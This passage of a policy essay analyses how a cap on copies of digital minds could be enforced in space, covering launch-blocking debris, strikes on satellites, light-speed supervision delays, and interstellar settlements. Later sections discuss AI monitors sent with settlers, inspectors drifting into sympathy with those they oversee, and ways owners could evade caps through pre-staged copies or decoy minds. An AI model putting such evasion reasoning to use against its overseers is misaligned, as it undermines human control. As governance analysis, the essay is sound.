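| After Kessler syndrome, pessimistic | 2 | 0.005 |
| The same with 50 times as much material | 100 | 0.25 |
| 59,000 tons of pellets released on purpose | 5,000 | 10 |
| 590,000 tons of pellets released on purpose | 50,000 | 100 |

A rocket could tolerate the debris in the third row, but an orbital data centre could not survive it, because it would suffer a fatal hit about every four days. Debris is therefore a far greater threat to computers in low orbit than to rockets passing through on their way to deeper space.

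The last two rows assume that someone fills low orbit with pellets a millimetre across and that every hit is fatal. At ten expected hits per launch, it would take about 15,000 attempts to have an even chance of getting one rocket through. At a hundred, no realistic number of attempts would be enough. Moorhouse gives 6,000 and 60,000 tons for these cases, but he converts kilograms to tons incorrectly, and his formula gives ten times as much. Carrying enough to block most launches would therefore take about 390 Starships rather than the 40 or so he estimates. At $1,000 per kilogram, that would cost $59 billion rather than $6 billion. He also thinks the real amount could be 10 to 1,000 times larger, because many hits would do no serious harm.

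Even before that correction, Moorhouse had come to think that blocking launches with debris was much less of a danger than he had expected. Nobody could prepare hundreds of launches full of sand or ball bearings without others noticing, and launch sites are easy to attack. The debris would also keep falling out of orbit, so the attacker would have to keep replacing it.

Shields also helped to persuade Moorhouse. Spacecraft such as the International Space Station have a thin outer sheet that shatters an incoming fragment into a spray, which a second wall behind it can absorb. He calculates that stopping a one-centimetre fragment travelling at 10 km a second would take an inner wall of aluminium 0.66 cm thick, set 20 cm behind the outer sheet, or a single solid wall 4.6 cm thick. On a rocket the size of a Falcon 9, the double-walled shielding would weigh 10 tons and the single wall 75. Shields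 that stopped 99% of fragments would reduce a hundred expected hits to one. He is less sure how well they would work against pellets designed to penetrate them.

Moorhouse also considers whether the world might deliberately block launches because it could no longer verify what rockets were carrying beyond Earth. He calls this very implausible, and it would wreck the satellites that governments need to monitor one another, though a government worried about secret colonies of digital minds might still be tempted. His study leaves out other ways of stopping a launch, such as sabotaging the launch site or shooting the rocket down as it climbs, which he says might work far better. Either would be an attack on another country if the rocket belonged to one.

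### The minds aboard

A missile can't destroy some of the minds on a satellite and spare the others. Suppose a satellite is allowed to run 100 minds and is running 120. The law might not specify which 20 are illegal. The owner broke the rule, and perhaps none of the 120 minds chose to be started. Coastguards don't sink a ferry for carrying too many passengers, and doing so would be no more justified if the owner had kidnapped them all.

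This concern already limits the use of force against civil aircraft. In 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, countries agreed to amend the main treaty on aviation to require states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked plane, because the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects. If digital minds had the legal status of persons, a court could apply the same reasoning to an attack on a satellite running them. No treaty gives satellites the protection that airliners have.

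Backups would make the attack less terrible. If a recent copy of each mind existed elsewhere, somebody could restart it. Bostrom and Shulman think a mind can survive being moved to another computer, which suggests that it might survive this too. It would still lose everything since the last backup, which could be nearly two years of experience for a mind sped up 100 times and backed up weekly. Other philosophers would say that the mind on the satellite had died and that the restarted one merely resembled it.

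Making the backups quickly could be difficult. Sending 120 brains one after another over a fast laser link would take 110 days, at the earlier estimate of 22 hours each. An owner who had kept older copies on the ground would need to send only the changes, but a government couldn't be sure from outside that those copies existed.

But backups also make the attack less useful, because the owner can run the minds again on any spare hardware, including other satellites in the same fleet. If nobody has backups, the attack permanently reduces the population by killing the minds. Destroying hardware would reduce the number of running minds without killing any only if the owner had good backups and nowhere to run them. The minds would then be stored indefinitely while a government or court decided how many could be restarted.

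A cap meant to protect elections or wages could hardly justify killing thousands of minds, especially when governments can deny the fleet votes and customers without attacking it. The case for force is harder to dismiss when the cap is meant to prevent suffering. If every mind on board were in unbearable pain and nobody could reach the controls, destroying the computer might be the only way to help. But a telescope can't detect suffering, and the owner would deny it. The attackers would be guessing, and if they were wrong, they would have killed a contented population.

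An owner could exploit these doubts by putting more minds on a satellite to make governments reluctant to attack it. The minds would not need to be real, since nobody outside could tell the difference. The tactic would fail against attackers who did not believe digital minds were possible.

If a government felt that it had to act, getting into the control system would be better than destroying the satellite. The government could save each mind, stop the extra instances and decide later which ones could run, without leaving any debris. A warning before a physical attack would give the owner time to make backups, but also time to move the minds elsewhere.

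## How does light-speed delay affect the supervision of fast minds?

A government can't order anyone to stop an illegal copy of a mind until it learns that the copy is running, and neither that news nor the order can travel faster than light. For a satellite in low orbit, the two signals together take about four thousandths of a second. For a settlement near Mars they can take 45 minutes, and a mind with a speed-up factor of 1,000 would live through a month in that time. But human officials usually take far longer to act than the signals take to travel, so most of a fast population's extra time would come from human delay.

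### How long a mind waits for an answer

The time that a mind experiences between sending a message and receiving the reply is:

subjective delay = s × 2d / c

Here s is the speed-up factor, d is the distance and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second. The distance is doubled because the message has to go out and the reply come back. The formula leaves out any time the other side spends reading or thinking.

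The Moon is 384,400 km from Earth, so a signal takes 2.6 seconds to go there and back. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human's would experience that as 43 minutes, and one running a million times faster as 30 days.

| Location | Distance from Earth | Delay at human speed | Speed-up factor 1,000 | Speed-up factor 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite directly overhead | 550 km | 3.7 milliseconds | 3.7 seconds | 1 hour |
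| Geostationary orbit | 35,786 km | 0.24 seconds | 4 minutes | 2.8 days |
| Moon | 384,400 km | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| Mars at its farthest | 401 million km | 45 minutes | 31 days | 85 years |
| Nearest star | 4.25 light-years | 8.5 years | 8,500 years | 8.5 million years |

Speeding up a mind lengthens the communication delays it experiences, as if everyone else had moved farther away. For a mind running a million times faster than a human's, light travels only 300 metres per second of experience, slightly faster than an airliner. A signal to a satellite 550 km overhead would seem to that mind to take longer than a signal from Earth to Mars does to us.

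### Why run fast, and what does it cost?

Computer chips already run at clock speeds millions of times higher than neurons' firing rates. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think that humanlike digital minds with enough hardware could run at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions. They also point out that the speedup benefits a mind that already exists, so a rich mind could buy itself a thousand subjective years of life in one calendar year.

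Minds might also run fast because of their work. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) uses economics to predict how a society of brain emulations would live, and expects a typical working emulation to run about 1,000 times faster than a human. Managers would run fast so they could coordinate more tasks, and a very fast programmer might spend a whole subjective lifetime on one piece of software. Rulers might run faster than the people they ruled.

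Hanson thinks hardware costs probably stay proportional to speed from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. If so, a year of experience costs the same at any speed in that range, and running a mind faster only means the money is spent sooner. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost to rise more steeply as speeds approach the limits of technology.

Today's language models reach such a limit quite early. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) calculates how fast several models can run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Splitting a model across more chips shortens the calculations, but the chips spend longer waiting for each other's results, and beyond a certain number of chips the model slows down. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reaches its top speed of 122 tokens a second on 48 chips. Newer hardware is faster, but the same trade-off applies.

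Customers also pay more than a proportional price for speed. When Anthropic first offered a fast version of its model Claude Opus 4.6, it charged up to six times the standard price per token for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. If cost were proportional to speed, the price per token would have stayed the same, because the extra hardware would have finished the work sooner. The price of fast output has since fallen, because either the premium shrank or the technology improved. Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists $40 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, while the fast version of Opus 4.6 started at $150. These prices include a profit and are weak evidence about emulated brains. Still, a speed-up factor of a million is much more speculative than one of 1,000.

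### Would fast minds stay close together?

Keith Henson, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, argues that fast minds would not spread through space. This was a change of view for Henson, who was active in the space settlement movement in the 1970s. He expects people to compete to think as fast as their hardware allows, largely because intelligence attracts partners. He also assumes that a community must be small enough that its members wait no more than two subjective seconds for a reply.

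If messages between minds must arrive within one subjective second, minds running a million times faster than humans must all be within 300 metres of each other. Henson imagines a hollow sphere of that diameter in the deep ocean, where cold seawater would carry away the heat. A single layer of computers, each ten centimetres across and running one mind, would cover the sphere. It would hold 28 million minds and use more than 500 gigawatts, over ten times the average power of all the world's data centres in 2024. Each tenfold increase in speed would cut the largest possible population to a hundredth, so a community running 100 million times faster than humans could have only 2,800 members.

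Two of Henson's figures for longer distances are much too high. At a speed-up factor of a million, he gives a delay of two months for the Moon and 2,169 years for a computer on the far side of the Earth's orbit. The correct figures are 30 days and 63 years. A 63-year exchange of letters is still very slow, but minds that don't age could complete several dozen in the time Henson allows for one.

Hanson replied in *Henson On Ems* that both of Henson's main assumptions are unreasonable. Emulations don't reproduce through sex, so competition would favour those that spent less on impressing partners. Running a million times faster should also cost a million times more. Hanson compares this to spending money like a billionaire, which may be attractive but which most people can't afford.

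His other objection is that conversation without delay has rarely determined the size of a society. People had integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and the world still has many cultures now that messages take almost no time. City size has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour.

Minds running 1,000 times faster than humans would have to live within 300 km of each other to get replies within two subjective seconds. If they could wait four subjective weeks, their society could stretch about 360 million km, most of the distance from Earth to Mars at its farthest. At a million times human speed, they could get a reply within four subjective weeks from nearly as far away as the Moon.

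Hanson's history seems the better guide to whether scattered minds could share a culture or a government, while Henson's standard is closer to what they would need to work together. Hanson is stricter than Henson about meetings. Hanson calculates that minds running 1,000 times faster than humans would have to be within 15 km of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality.

Hanson also expects few emulations to go into space, because physical travel would seem very slow to them. A mind could avoid the wait by travelling as data or staying switched off, but somebody would still have to ship the hardware. Hanson predicts an economy that doubles every few weeks. If it doubled every month, an investor who sent chips on a seven-month voyage to Mars would need a 128-fold return to match investing the money at home.

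That might discourage most investors, but a few exceptions would be enough to settle space. Tim Freeman, a reader, commented on Henson's essay that small communities could still fill the universe if each founded more than one new community. He expected "squabbling fiefdoms" to result. A cap on copies would be especially hard to enforce among them, because no central authority could accept it for all of them.

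### Why very fast minds need compact computers

Delay also limits the size of a computer that runs a fast mind. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Anders Sandberg compares the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time each part takes to complete a step. In a human brain these times are similar, since signals take up to 100 milliseconds and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second. A planet-sized computer whose parts had to stay synchronized could complete only about 25 steps a second.

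If a mind is to run 1,000 times faster than a brain, with signal delays that are no longer relative to its speed of thought, its signals can take no more than 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels 30 km in that time. If a mind at ordinary speed uses one kilowatt, the faster mind would need a megawatt, or nine of SpaceX's AI1 satellites, which could easily fly within 30 km of each other.

A mind running a million times faster would need a gigawatt of computing within 30 metres. In orbit, that computer would need about 1.6 million square metres of radiators, by Forethought's figure for panels at 20 °C, and a way to pump heat to them. Henson put his minds in the sea because of this cooling problem, and he assumed each would use only 20 kilowatts. Unless chips become that efficient, the fastest minds will probably stay on Earth.

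Sandberg doesn't think delay rules out larger systems. Groups of fast parts could each stay synchronised internally and exchange messages with other groups less often. A civilisation built this way could deal with the outside universe at a convenient pace, even if the universe seemed frozen to its individual members. Its government might then act much more slowly than its citizens, as governments do now. Even a settlement willing to obey an order from Earth might take years of its members' subjective time to agree to do so.

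### A violation near Mars

Suppose a settlement near Mars has one gigawatt of computing and permission to run a single mind, with a speed-up factor of 1,000. The rest of the hardware is idle. Mars is at its farthest from Earth when the owner starts making copies, and an accurate meter reports the first copy immediately.

Copying a mind stored in one terabyte takes 80 seconds over a fast laser link. If every copy is then copied in turn, the population doubles every 80 seconds:

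1. After 13 minutes, ten doublings have produced 1,024 minds, and the hardware is full.
2. After 22 minutes, the report of the first illegal copy reaches Earth.
3. After 45 minutes, the order to stop reaches the settlement, if Earth replied instantly.

By then the original mind has lived 31 days since the violation. With unlimited hardware, there would have been time for 33 doublings, enough to turn one mind into 8.6 billion.

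A brain emulation of 1,000 terabytes would take 22 hours to copy over the same link, so the order from Earth would arrive before the first copy was finished. But the owner could store a file on every computer in advance, which would not break any cap, and later start them all at once.

If cost is proportional to speed, the speed of the minds doesn't change how much experience the settlement can produce before the order arrives.

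| Speed-up factor | Minds a gigawatt can run | Experience of each in 45 minutes | Total experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 45 minutes | 85 years |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31 days | 85 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 85 years | 85 years |

If the cap limited subjective years, the breach would be equally large in all three cases, but the danger to Earth would differ. A million people with 45 minutes each could do little more than argue about what to do. A single mind with 85 years could design a defence, hide its backups and prepare a strong legal case.

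The settlement could also ignore the order, since it is only a message. If Earth then sent a spacecraft on a seven-month voyage, minds with a speed-up factor of 1,000 would experience nearly six centuries before it arrived.

### In low orbit, officials are slower than light

If the same minds were in low orbit, a signal's round trip to the ground would take only 3.7 subjective seconds, but they would wait much longer for a person to write a reply.

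| Event | Clock time | Experience at a speed-up factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A signal goes to a satellite 550 km up and back | 3.7 milliseconds | 3.7 seconds |
| An official reads an alert | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| A regulator's office closes for the night | 16 hours | 1.8 years |
| The FCC takes comments on a licence application | 30 days | 82 years |
| The FCC contacts Swarm after its illegal launch | 54 days | 148 years |
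| Iran tries to have Starlink terminals switched off | 3.5 years | 3,500 years |

Moving the satellite farther away would make little difference to the slower events. Even at Neptune's distance from the Sun, a signal's round trip would take about eight hours, so the FCC's 54 days would still account for nearly all of the delay.

A program on the ground could act much faster than an official. It could compare the number of instances with the cap and send a stop order within milliseconds. Even if the satellite were on the far side of the Earth, relaying the signals there and back would take only about two subjective minutes.

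An automatic order would sometimes be wrong, so pausing minds would be better than deleting them. Judges could then take a month to decide a case, and the paused mind would not experience the wait. It would still lose something if its friends kept running, because they would live through 82 years without it during that month.

### Supervisors on the spot

A program on Earth would respond too late to supervise fast minds near Mars, so the supervision would have to happen there. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* argues that "jurisdiction begins to decay with distance" once facts can change before instructions arrive. It predicts that authority will move into local systems, and suggests that embargoes might work through expiring access keys.

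Expiring keys would make a stop order harder to ignore, but wouldn't make it arrive sooner. Supervisors on Earth would stop sending keys only after they heard about a violation, and the keys already on their way would still work. A meter built into the settlement's computers could block an extra copy before it started running.

Organisations already act quickly at a distance by deciding in advance what to do. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a shop. An employee can step in at once because the company set up the job and the procedures long before. This works for foreseeable offences, but an owner with decades of subjective time to look for a loophole would probably find one that nobody on Earth had foreseen.

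Earth could send digital inspectors that ran as fast as the minds they supervised, though the cap would need an exception for them. Hanson suggests police could use short-lived copies of officers to study private information and report only violations of the law, which would reduce the harm to privacy. He still thinks the surveillance needed to limit copying worldwide would be hard to manage.

A permanent inspector might come to sympathise with the settlement. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, it would experience a thousand years there each calendar year and wait what felt like up to a month for each reply from its employer. To reduce this risk, Earth could regularly replace it with a fresh copy sent by radio.

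Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, compare today's space companies with the East India Companies. In 1773 the British government appointed a governor-general to oversee the English company's rule in India, but it didn't take direct control of the company's territories until 1858. They blame the government's weak control mainly on monopoly, unclear law, rivalry between states and the government's dependence on the company. A government that depended on a space settlement's work might therefore fail to control it even if messages were instant.

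Another option is to limit speed according to distance. If a law required that an answer from Earth always arrive within one subjective day, minds on the Moon could run at up to about 34,000 times human speed, but those near Mars at only 32 times human speed. Regulators would need access to the computers to enforce this.

### Who would choose to live so far away?

The delay that hampers a supervisor on Earth also hampers any mind near Mars that deals with Earth. A customer might wait 45 minutes for an answer that a satellite in low orbit could give almost at once. Financial trading would not be feasible. Henson notes that trading firms already move their computers closer to New York's internet connections to save a few microseconds.

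The delay would matter much less for long jobs. A mind with a speed-up factor of 1,000 could finish a report that takes a year of subjective time in less than nine hours, and few customers would mind waiting another 45 minutes. But the mind would wait up to a month of subjective time for replies from equally fast colleagues on Earth, so it would lose touch with them.

Light-speed delay would matter least to slow minds. Hanson expects emulations to retire to slow speeds because running slowly would be very cheap. For a mind near Mars running at a thousandth of human speed, a reply from Earth would take less than three subjective seconds. Supervision from Earth would also work quite well, since extra copies would have experienced almost nothing by the time the order to stop them arrived.

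Fast minds would give up a lot by moving to Mars, so those that chose to go would probably have little interest in Earth's customers, elections or welfare payments. They would be hard to supervise from Earth, but there would also be fewer reasons to limit their number. The worrying exception is an owner who goes there to escape rules against making minds suffer, because the minds would have to wait longest for help.

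## Could a limit reach computing that no longer depends on Earth?

An owner who went to Mars to escape a cap on copies of digital minds would still need replacement chips from Earth, and governments could block the supply. They would lose this leverage over a settlement that made its own computers, but no such settlement exists or is close to existing. If one were ever built, governments on Earth could impose a cap there only through rules and machines that the settlers had taken with them, or by force.

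### What a settlement would have to make for itself

A settlement of digital minds would be easier to supply than a human one. According to *Space governance*, a guide by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, a human base on Mars would at first need a continual supply of parts, fuel and people, and truly self-sustaining settlements are a long way off. Aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin's plan for self-sufficiency on Mars includes giving the planet a breathable atmosphere. Digital minds would need electricity, cooling and working computers, but not air, food or soil.

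Electricity is the easiest of these to supply. Sunlight is free, and Blue Origin has made solar cells on Earth from imitation lunar soil. But panels wear out, so the settlement would have to keep making new ones.

Obtaining raw materials in space is further off. The Moon and many asteroids contain silicon and metals, but spacecraft have brought back only tiny samples of asteroids, including about 5 grams on Japan's Hayabusa2 and about 120 grams on NASA's OSIRIS-REx. Nobody has run a mine or a refinery in space.

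Chips would be the hardest thing to make. A modern chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies nearly all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts. The factories also use very pure water and many chemicals, which would be hard to produce on the Moon because it has little hydrogen, carbon or nitrogen. A settlement could start with cruder chips, but these would need more power to do the same computation. If they were a hundred times less efficient, a gigawatt would run 10,000 minds instead of a million.

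In *Can Humanity Escape the Earth?*, Widdowson suggests that an isolated territory's size limits the technology it can achieve. When Europeans began exploring, the Old World, the Americas and Australia ranked in the same order by size, population and technology. By that reasoning, a few hundred settlers could never run a chip industry. Digital minds weaken the argument, because a settlement could copy its best engineers as long as it had computers to run them. A strict cap on copies might help keep a settlement dependent on Earth, unless ordinary robots and software could do the engineers' work.

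A settlement could also put off the problem by bringing spare chips. If 9% of its running chips failed each year, as Forethought assumes, it would need nine times as many replacements over a century as it had chips running at once. If it arrived with ten times as many chips as it needed, and the spares kept well in storage, it could last about 100 years without a delivery. At Forethought's hardware prices, that would cost about $256 billion for a million minds, but only about $2.6 billion for a refuge of 10,000. A small refuge might escape Earth's control of chips for a long time without making its own.

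### Factories that build factories

The quickest way to independence would be a factory that could build copies of itself. In 1980 a NASA study group sketched one for the Moon. It would start as 100 tons of robots and equipment and copy itself in about a year. The group expected Earth to keep supplying light but hard-to-make parts, such as electronics. Under a plan like that, Earth could still limit the number of computers by restricting the supply of electronics, even after the settlement could make almost everything else.

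Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw materials, so this is still a hypothesis. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that robots could begin to mine the Solar System at a profit, and that self-replicating probes might later carry civilisation to other stars. They point out that living things already copy themselves. An acorn weighing about a gram can turn soil and sunlight into an oak and eventually a forest, and they see no obvious reason why the seed of a civilisation should weigh more than about ten grams. But an acorn grows in soil, water and air that suit it, and unlike a factory that sustains computing in space, it doesn't have to make computer chips.

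If such factories worked, their growth would look slow until near the end. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg have described how machines could dismantle Mercury and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. The mining would take 31 years, but the machines would dig up 99% of the material in the last four. A government that waited for clear signs of a runaway settlement might have very little time to respond.

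### Could the first mover shut others out?

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a country or company with a temporary lead could seize resources in space and dominate everyone else without attacking anyone. Far more solar energy is available in space than on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

Suppose two countries build identical factories that double in number every year, and one country starts five years after the other. The late starter will always have a thirty-second as many factories. To match the leader, it would have had to start with 32 factories instead of one. If the leader also reaches the best asteroids first, the late starter may never catch up. The leader could also try to block its rivals' launches, though debris would be a poor way to do it.

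Existing law might not stop the first country to build large-scale industry in space from dominating it. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states from claiming territory in space, but the United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws that let companies own the resources they extract there. If the dominant country supported a copy cap, it might be the only power able to enforce the cap throughout the Solar System. If it opposed the cap, it could run as many digital minds as it liked, and no other country would have enough industry in space to stop it.

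A lead could last even longer in other star systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems would probably be easier to defend than to attack, since settlers could surround theirs with dust that would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2016) models two civilisations that start far apart and at different times. In his model, almost any civilisation that can see another one expanding has already lost some of the space it could have reached. Faster ships help the later civilisation only up to a certain speed, beyond which they help the earlier one more.

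### Why settle the rules early?

MacAskill and Moorhouse want countries to agree on rules for space before anyone has such a lead. One reason is that they expect governments to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years.

Another reason is that countries bargain more fairly before they know who will win. A government that might lose the race should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but once it has won, it has no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest requiring UN approval before anyone claims or uses resources in space. Such a rule might be easier to accept today if it took effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

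80,000 Hours adds that governments may find it easier to agree about distant stars than about nearby asteroids, because none expects to profit from the stars soon. It also cites the American constitution as a founding document that kept its influence while the population grew roughly a hundredfold.

But the guide also presents two strong objections, that later governments may ignore early rules and that the rules may last but turn out to be bad. Both apply to a copy cap, since nobody yet knows what a digital mind would need or how to count one. Governments would do better to agree now on who must approve a departure, and wait to cap the number of copies until they know more.

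### Stone's argument about distant settlements

Jordan Stone argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that settling other stars would create a vast number of independent actors whom no government could reliably restrain. He worries mainly about technologies that might destroy a whole galaxy. For example, an experiment might set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and tear matter apart. Even if each settlement is very unlikely to cause such a disaster, Stone thinks one almost certainly will, given enough settlements and enough time.

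Stone has also asked whether any structure could stop every settlement from creating digital minds that suffer. He thinks that if such minds are possible, at least one of several thousand advanced settlements would almost certainly create them in enormous numbers.

If each of n settlements has an independent chance p of breaking the limit, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a thousand settlements, this is more than 99.9% if p is 1 in 100, about 10% if p is 1 in 10,000, and 0.1% if p is 1 in a million. With 100 million settlements, at least one breach is close to certain in all three cases.

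A commenter on Stone's essay, MichaelStJules, suspects Stone treats the risks as more independent than they are. If every settlement starts with the same software and the same laws, they may all be safe, or very many may fail in the same way. The philosopher Toby Ord, another commenter, thinks the number of separate governments matters more than the number of people, because nobody may be able to restrain the most irresponsible star system, whereas a well-governed one can restrain any of its own citizens.

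*Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) is more pessimistic still, and holds that the speed of light rules out any government of the whole galaxy.

A settlement that runs more minds than a copy cap allows mostly affects itself, unless it grows strong enough to threaten its neighbours. A cap that 99% of settlements obeyed would still prevent most of the harm, whereas a ban on galaxy-destroying experiments fails if even one settlement ignores it. Stone would not be satisfied with 99%, because he thinks people who could prevent terrible suffering in even a few star systems have a duty to do so.

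### Rules and monitors that travel with the settlers

The most direct reply to Stone is that Earth wouldn't have to supervise settlers from a distance. A commenter called Buck expects people to send AI monitors with them to enforce the law on the spot. Lukas Finnveden agrees, and adds that because interstellar travel is so slow and difficult, very capable AI will probably exist well before it, leaving plenty of time to work out a solution. Ord would bind all settlements to a common constitution that banned, for instance, hostile acts against one another.

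Ord also suggests settlements that could do little harm. Some might contain only robots that collect energy. In others, people would live in virtual worlds maintained by machines, with no means of affecting anything outside. They couldn't start extra copies of themselves, because they couldn't reach the hardware. They also couldn't escape if the machines' designers had treated them badly.

Stone's galactic government would have to travel with the settlers or ahead of them, and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. It would have to know every way of causing a disaster or mass suffering, observe any activity that might lead to either, and be able to stop it. He remarks that some of these conditions practically describe God. A monitor that enforced only a copy cap could be more modest, since it would need to watch little besides computers and the factories that made them.

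Another commenter, Jelle Donders, hoped that settlements could become safe from one another by moving apart at great speed. Dan Keys pointed out that a signal could still catch up. If two ships leave Earth in opposite directions at 70% of the speed of light, each sees the other receding at 94% of the speed of light. The expansion of the universe would eventually put them out of each other's reach, but only after about 20 billion years, according to an estimate Keys got from an AI model. Neighbours also could not send inspectors to a settlement they could not reach.

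Strong control could itself become a tyranny. Aviel Parrack long opposed powerful space government for this reason, and still fears one that becomes corrupt or incompetent and cannot be removed. The possibility that star systems are easy to defend at least partly changed Parrack's mind. If they are, neighbours could not stop settlers from torturing digital minds, however many ships they sent. Parrack tentatively proposes enforcers with overwhelming force but very narrow powers, and definitions of catastrophe and tyranny that later generations could amend.

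A monitor that only counted instances would be much less oppressive than one that judged how people lived. But it would still need enough force to shut down a computer against its owner's will, and whoever gained control of it could use that force for something else.

### Copying can outrun expansion

Even settlers who answer to nobody would face a limit on their numbers. Suppose they set out in every direction at the speed of light, c, and useful matter has the same density everywhere. After t years they can have reached a sphere of radius ct. The resources R within reach are proportional to its volume:

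R ∝ (4/3)π(ct)³

A quantity proportional to t³ grows at a rate of 3/t, so the settlers' resources would grow by 30% a year after ten years, 3% a year after a century and 0.3% a year after a thousand years. A population of minds can keep growing at a constant rate r if each mind keeps being copied at the same rate. The growth rate of its resources falls below r after t = 3/r.

| Growth of the population | Overtakes growth of resources after | Distance reached by then |
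|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 300 years | 300 light-years |
| 3% a year | 100 years | 100 light-years |
| doubling every year | 4.3 years | 4.3 light-years |
| doubling every month | 4.3 months | 0.36 light-years |

A population that doubled every year would start to grow faster than the sphere of space it could reach when that sphere extended to about the nearest star. Each mind's share would then start to shrink, though the resources wouldn't run out immediately. At 3% annual growth, the sphere grows a thousandfold between year 100 and year 1,000, while the population grows about 500-billionfold, so each mind's share falls by a factor of about 500 million.

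*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) describes an earlier version of this calculation by Colin McInnes, who called the limit a "light cage". He started with a sphere the size of the Earth and expanded it just fast enough to keep the population density from rising. At 1% growth, the edge has to move faster than light once it is 300 light-years out. That is the same distance as in the table, but reaching it takes about 8,000 years because the settlers spread slowly at first. McInnes concluded that the population must slow its growth before then or collapse.

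Real resources are less evenly spread than the formula assumes. The nearest big gain is the Sun, which gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A population that already used all of Earth's sunlight could grow at 3% a year for about 700 years before it used all of the Sun's output, or for 31 years if it doubled every year. Much farther out, the settlers would reach the top and bottom of our galaxy's fairly thin disc, and their resources would then grow more like t² than t³. The Debrief's *cosmic expansion* explains that galaxies far enough away are permanently out of reach because the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

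Better computers could do more with the same resources, but not indefinitely. Vinding (2020), in *The future of growth*, cites the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, who calculated that no civilisation could keep doubling its processing power at the pace of Moore's law (roughly every two years) for more than 600 years, even if it spread at the speed of light.

Expanding into space can postpone scarcity, perhaps for centuries, but can't end it. If nobody limited copying, digital minds would multiply until each could barely pay for its own hardware. Settlers in space might eventually want their own limit on the number of minds, even if they had left Earth to escape one.

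### What could Earth do before they leave?

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time or without wide approval. Stone wants a ban until people have worked out how to govern a galaxy. Waiting a few decades would make little difference, since stars will last for many billions of years. But a ban needs the agreement of every country able to launch such a mission, and some way to detect and stop anyone who tries. It would also keep minds in the Solar System even if they had good reasons to leave.

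A fast ship would be hard to launch in secret because it needs so much energy. Accelerating one kilogram to 99% of the speed of light takes at least 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, roughly what the whole world uses in eight hours. Reaching 1% of the speed of light takes only 4.5 × 10¹² joules, which a large nuclear reactor produces in about 75 minutes. At that speed, the journey to the nearest star would take more than 400 years, but minds switched off on the way wouldn't notice. A ban might therefore stop fast ships but miss a small, slow one. Stone thinks that a faster ship could later overtake a slow mission and bring its settlers under common rules.

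A ban would be much harder to enforce once somebody had a large industry in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sending ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's energy output. A settlement that captured even a thousandth of that output could supply the energy within a day. Governments would have to regulate the solar collectors as well as the ships.

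Earth could license settlers to leave on the condition that their computers have limits built in. Chips with sealed meters could enforce a cap until the settlers made their own chips. Monitors would then have to control the chip factories as well, and every new settlement would need the same monitors and the same rule. The monitors could be regularly replaced with fresh copies of a saved model, as Earth might do with its inspectors near Mars, which could keep them from drifting over thousands of years.

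A limit that could not be changed after launch would also preserve mistakes. If legislators adopted a cap of zero out of ignorance, it could remain in force long after everyone had learned better. 80,000 Hours suggests requiring uncrewed missions to be able to respond to messages from Earth after launch, which would allow corrections. But anyone who forged a message or seized the transmitter could then rewrite the rules. Requiring several independent authorities to sign each change would make that harder.

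The licence would also have to specify what the cap applied to. A single cap across all settlements would not work, because no settlement could know how many minds the others were running. A fixed cap for each star system would be easier to check, and the total allowed would then grow only as fast as settlers reached new stars. The founders might respond by settling more stars.

**Governments could accept that the cap ends at some distance.** They would let settlers go, stop counting their copies beyond an agreed boundary, and keep control over who could return, vote or run on computers near Earth. This would take less enforcement than the other options, but governments would need more trust. They would have to be confident that they could defend themselves against a settlement that outgrew them. The risk is smaller if star systems really are easy to defend, and greater for a settlement in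 our own Solar System, which could compete with Earth for asteroids and sunlight.

They would also have to accept that they couldn't help minds that suffered beyond the boundary. Before a mission left, they could reduce the risk by checking how the first minds would live and by refusing to license founders who wanted absolute power over their copies. But these measures would protect later generations only if the settlers kept to the same standards.
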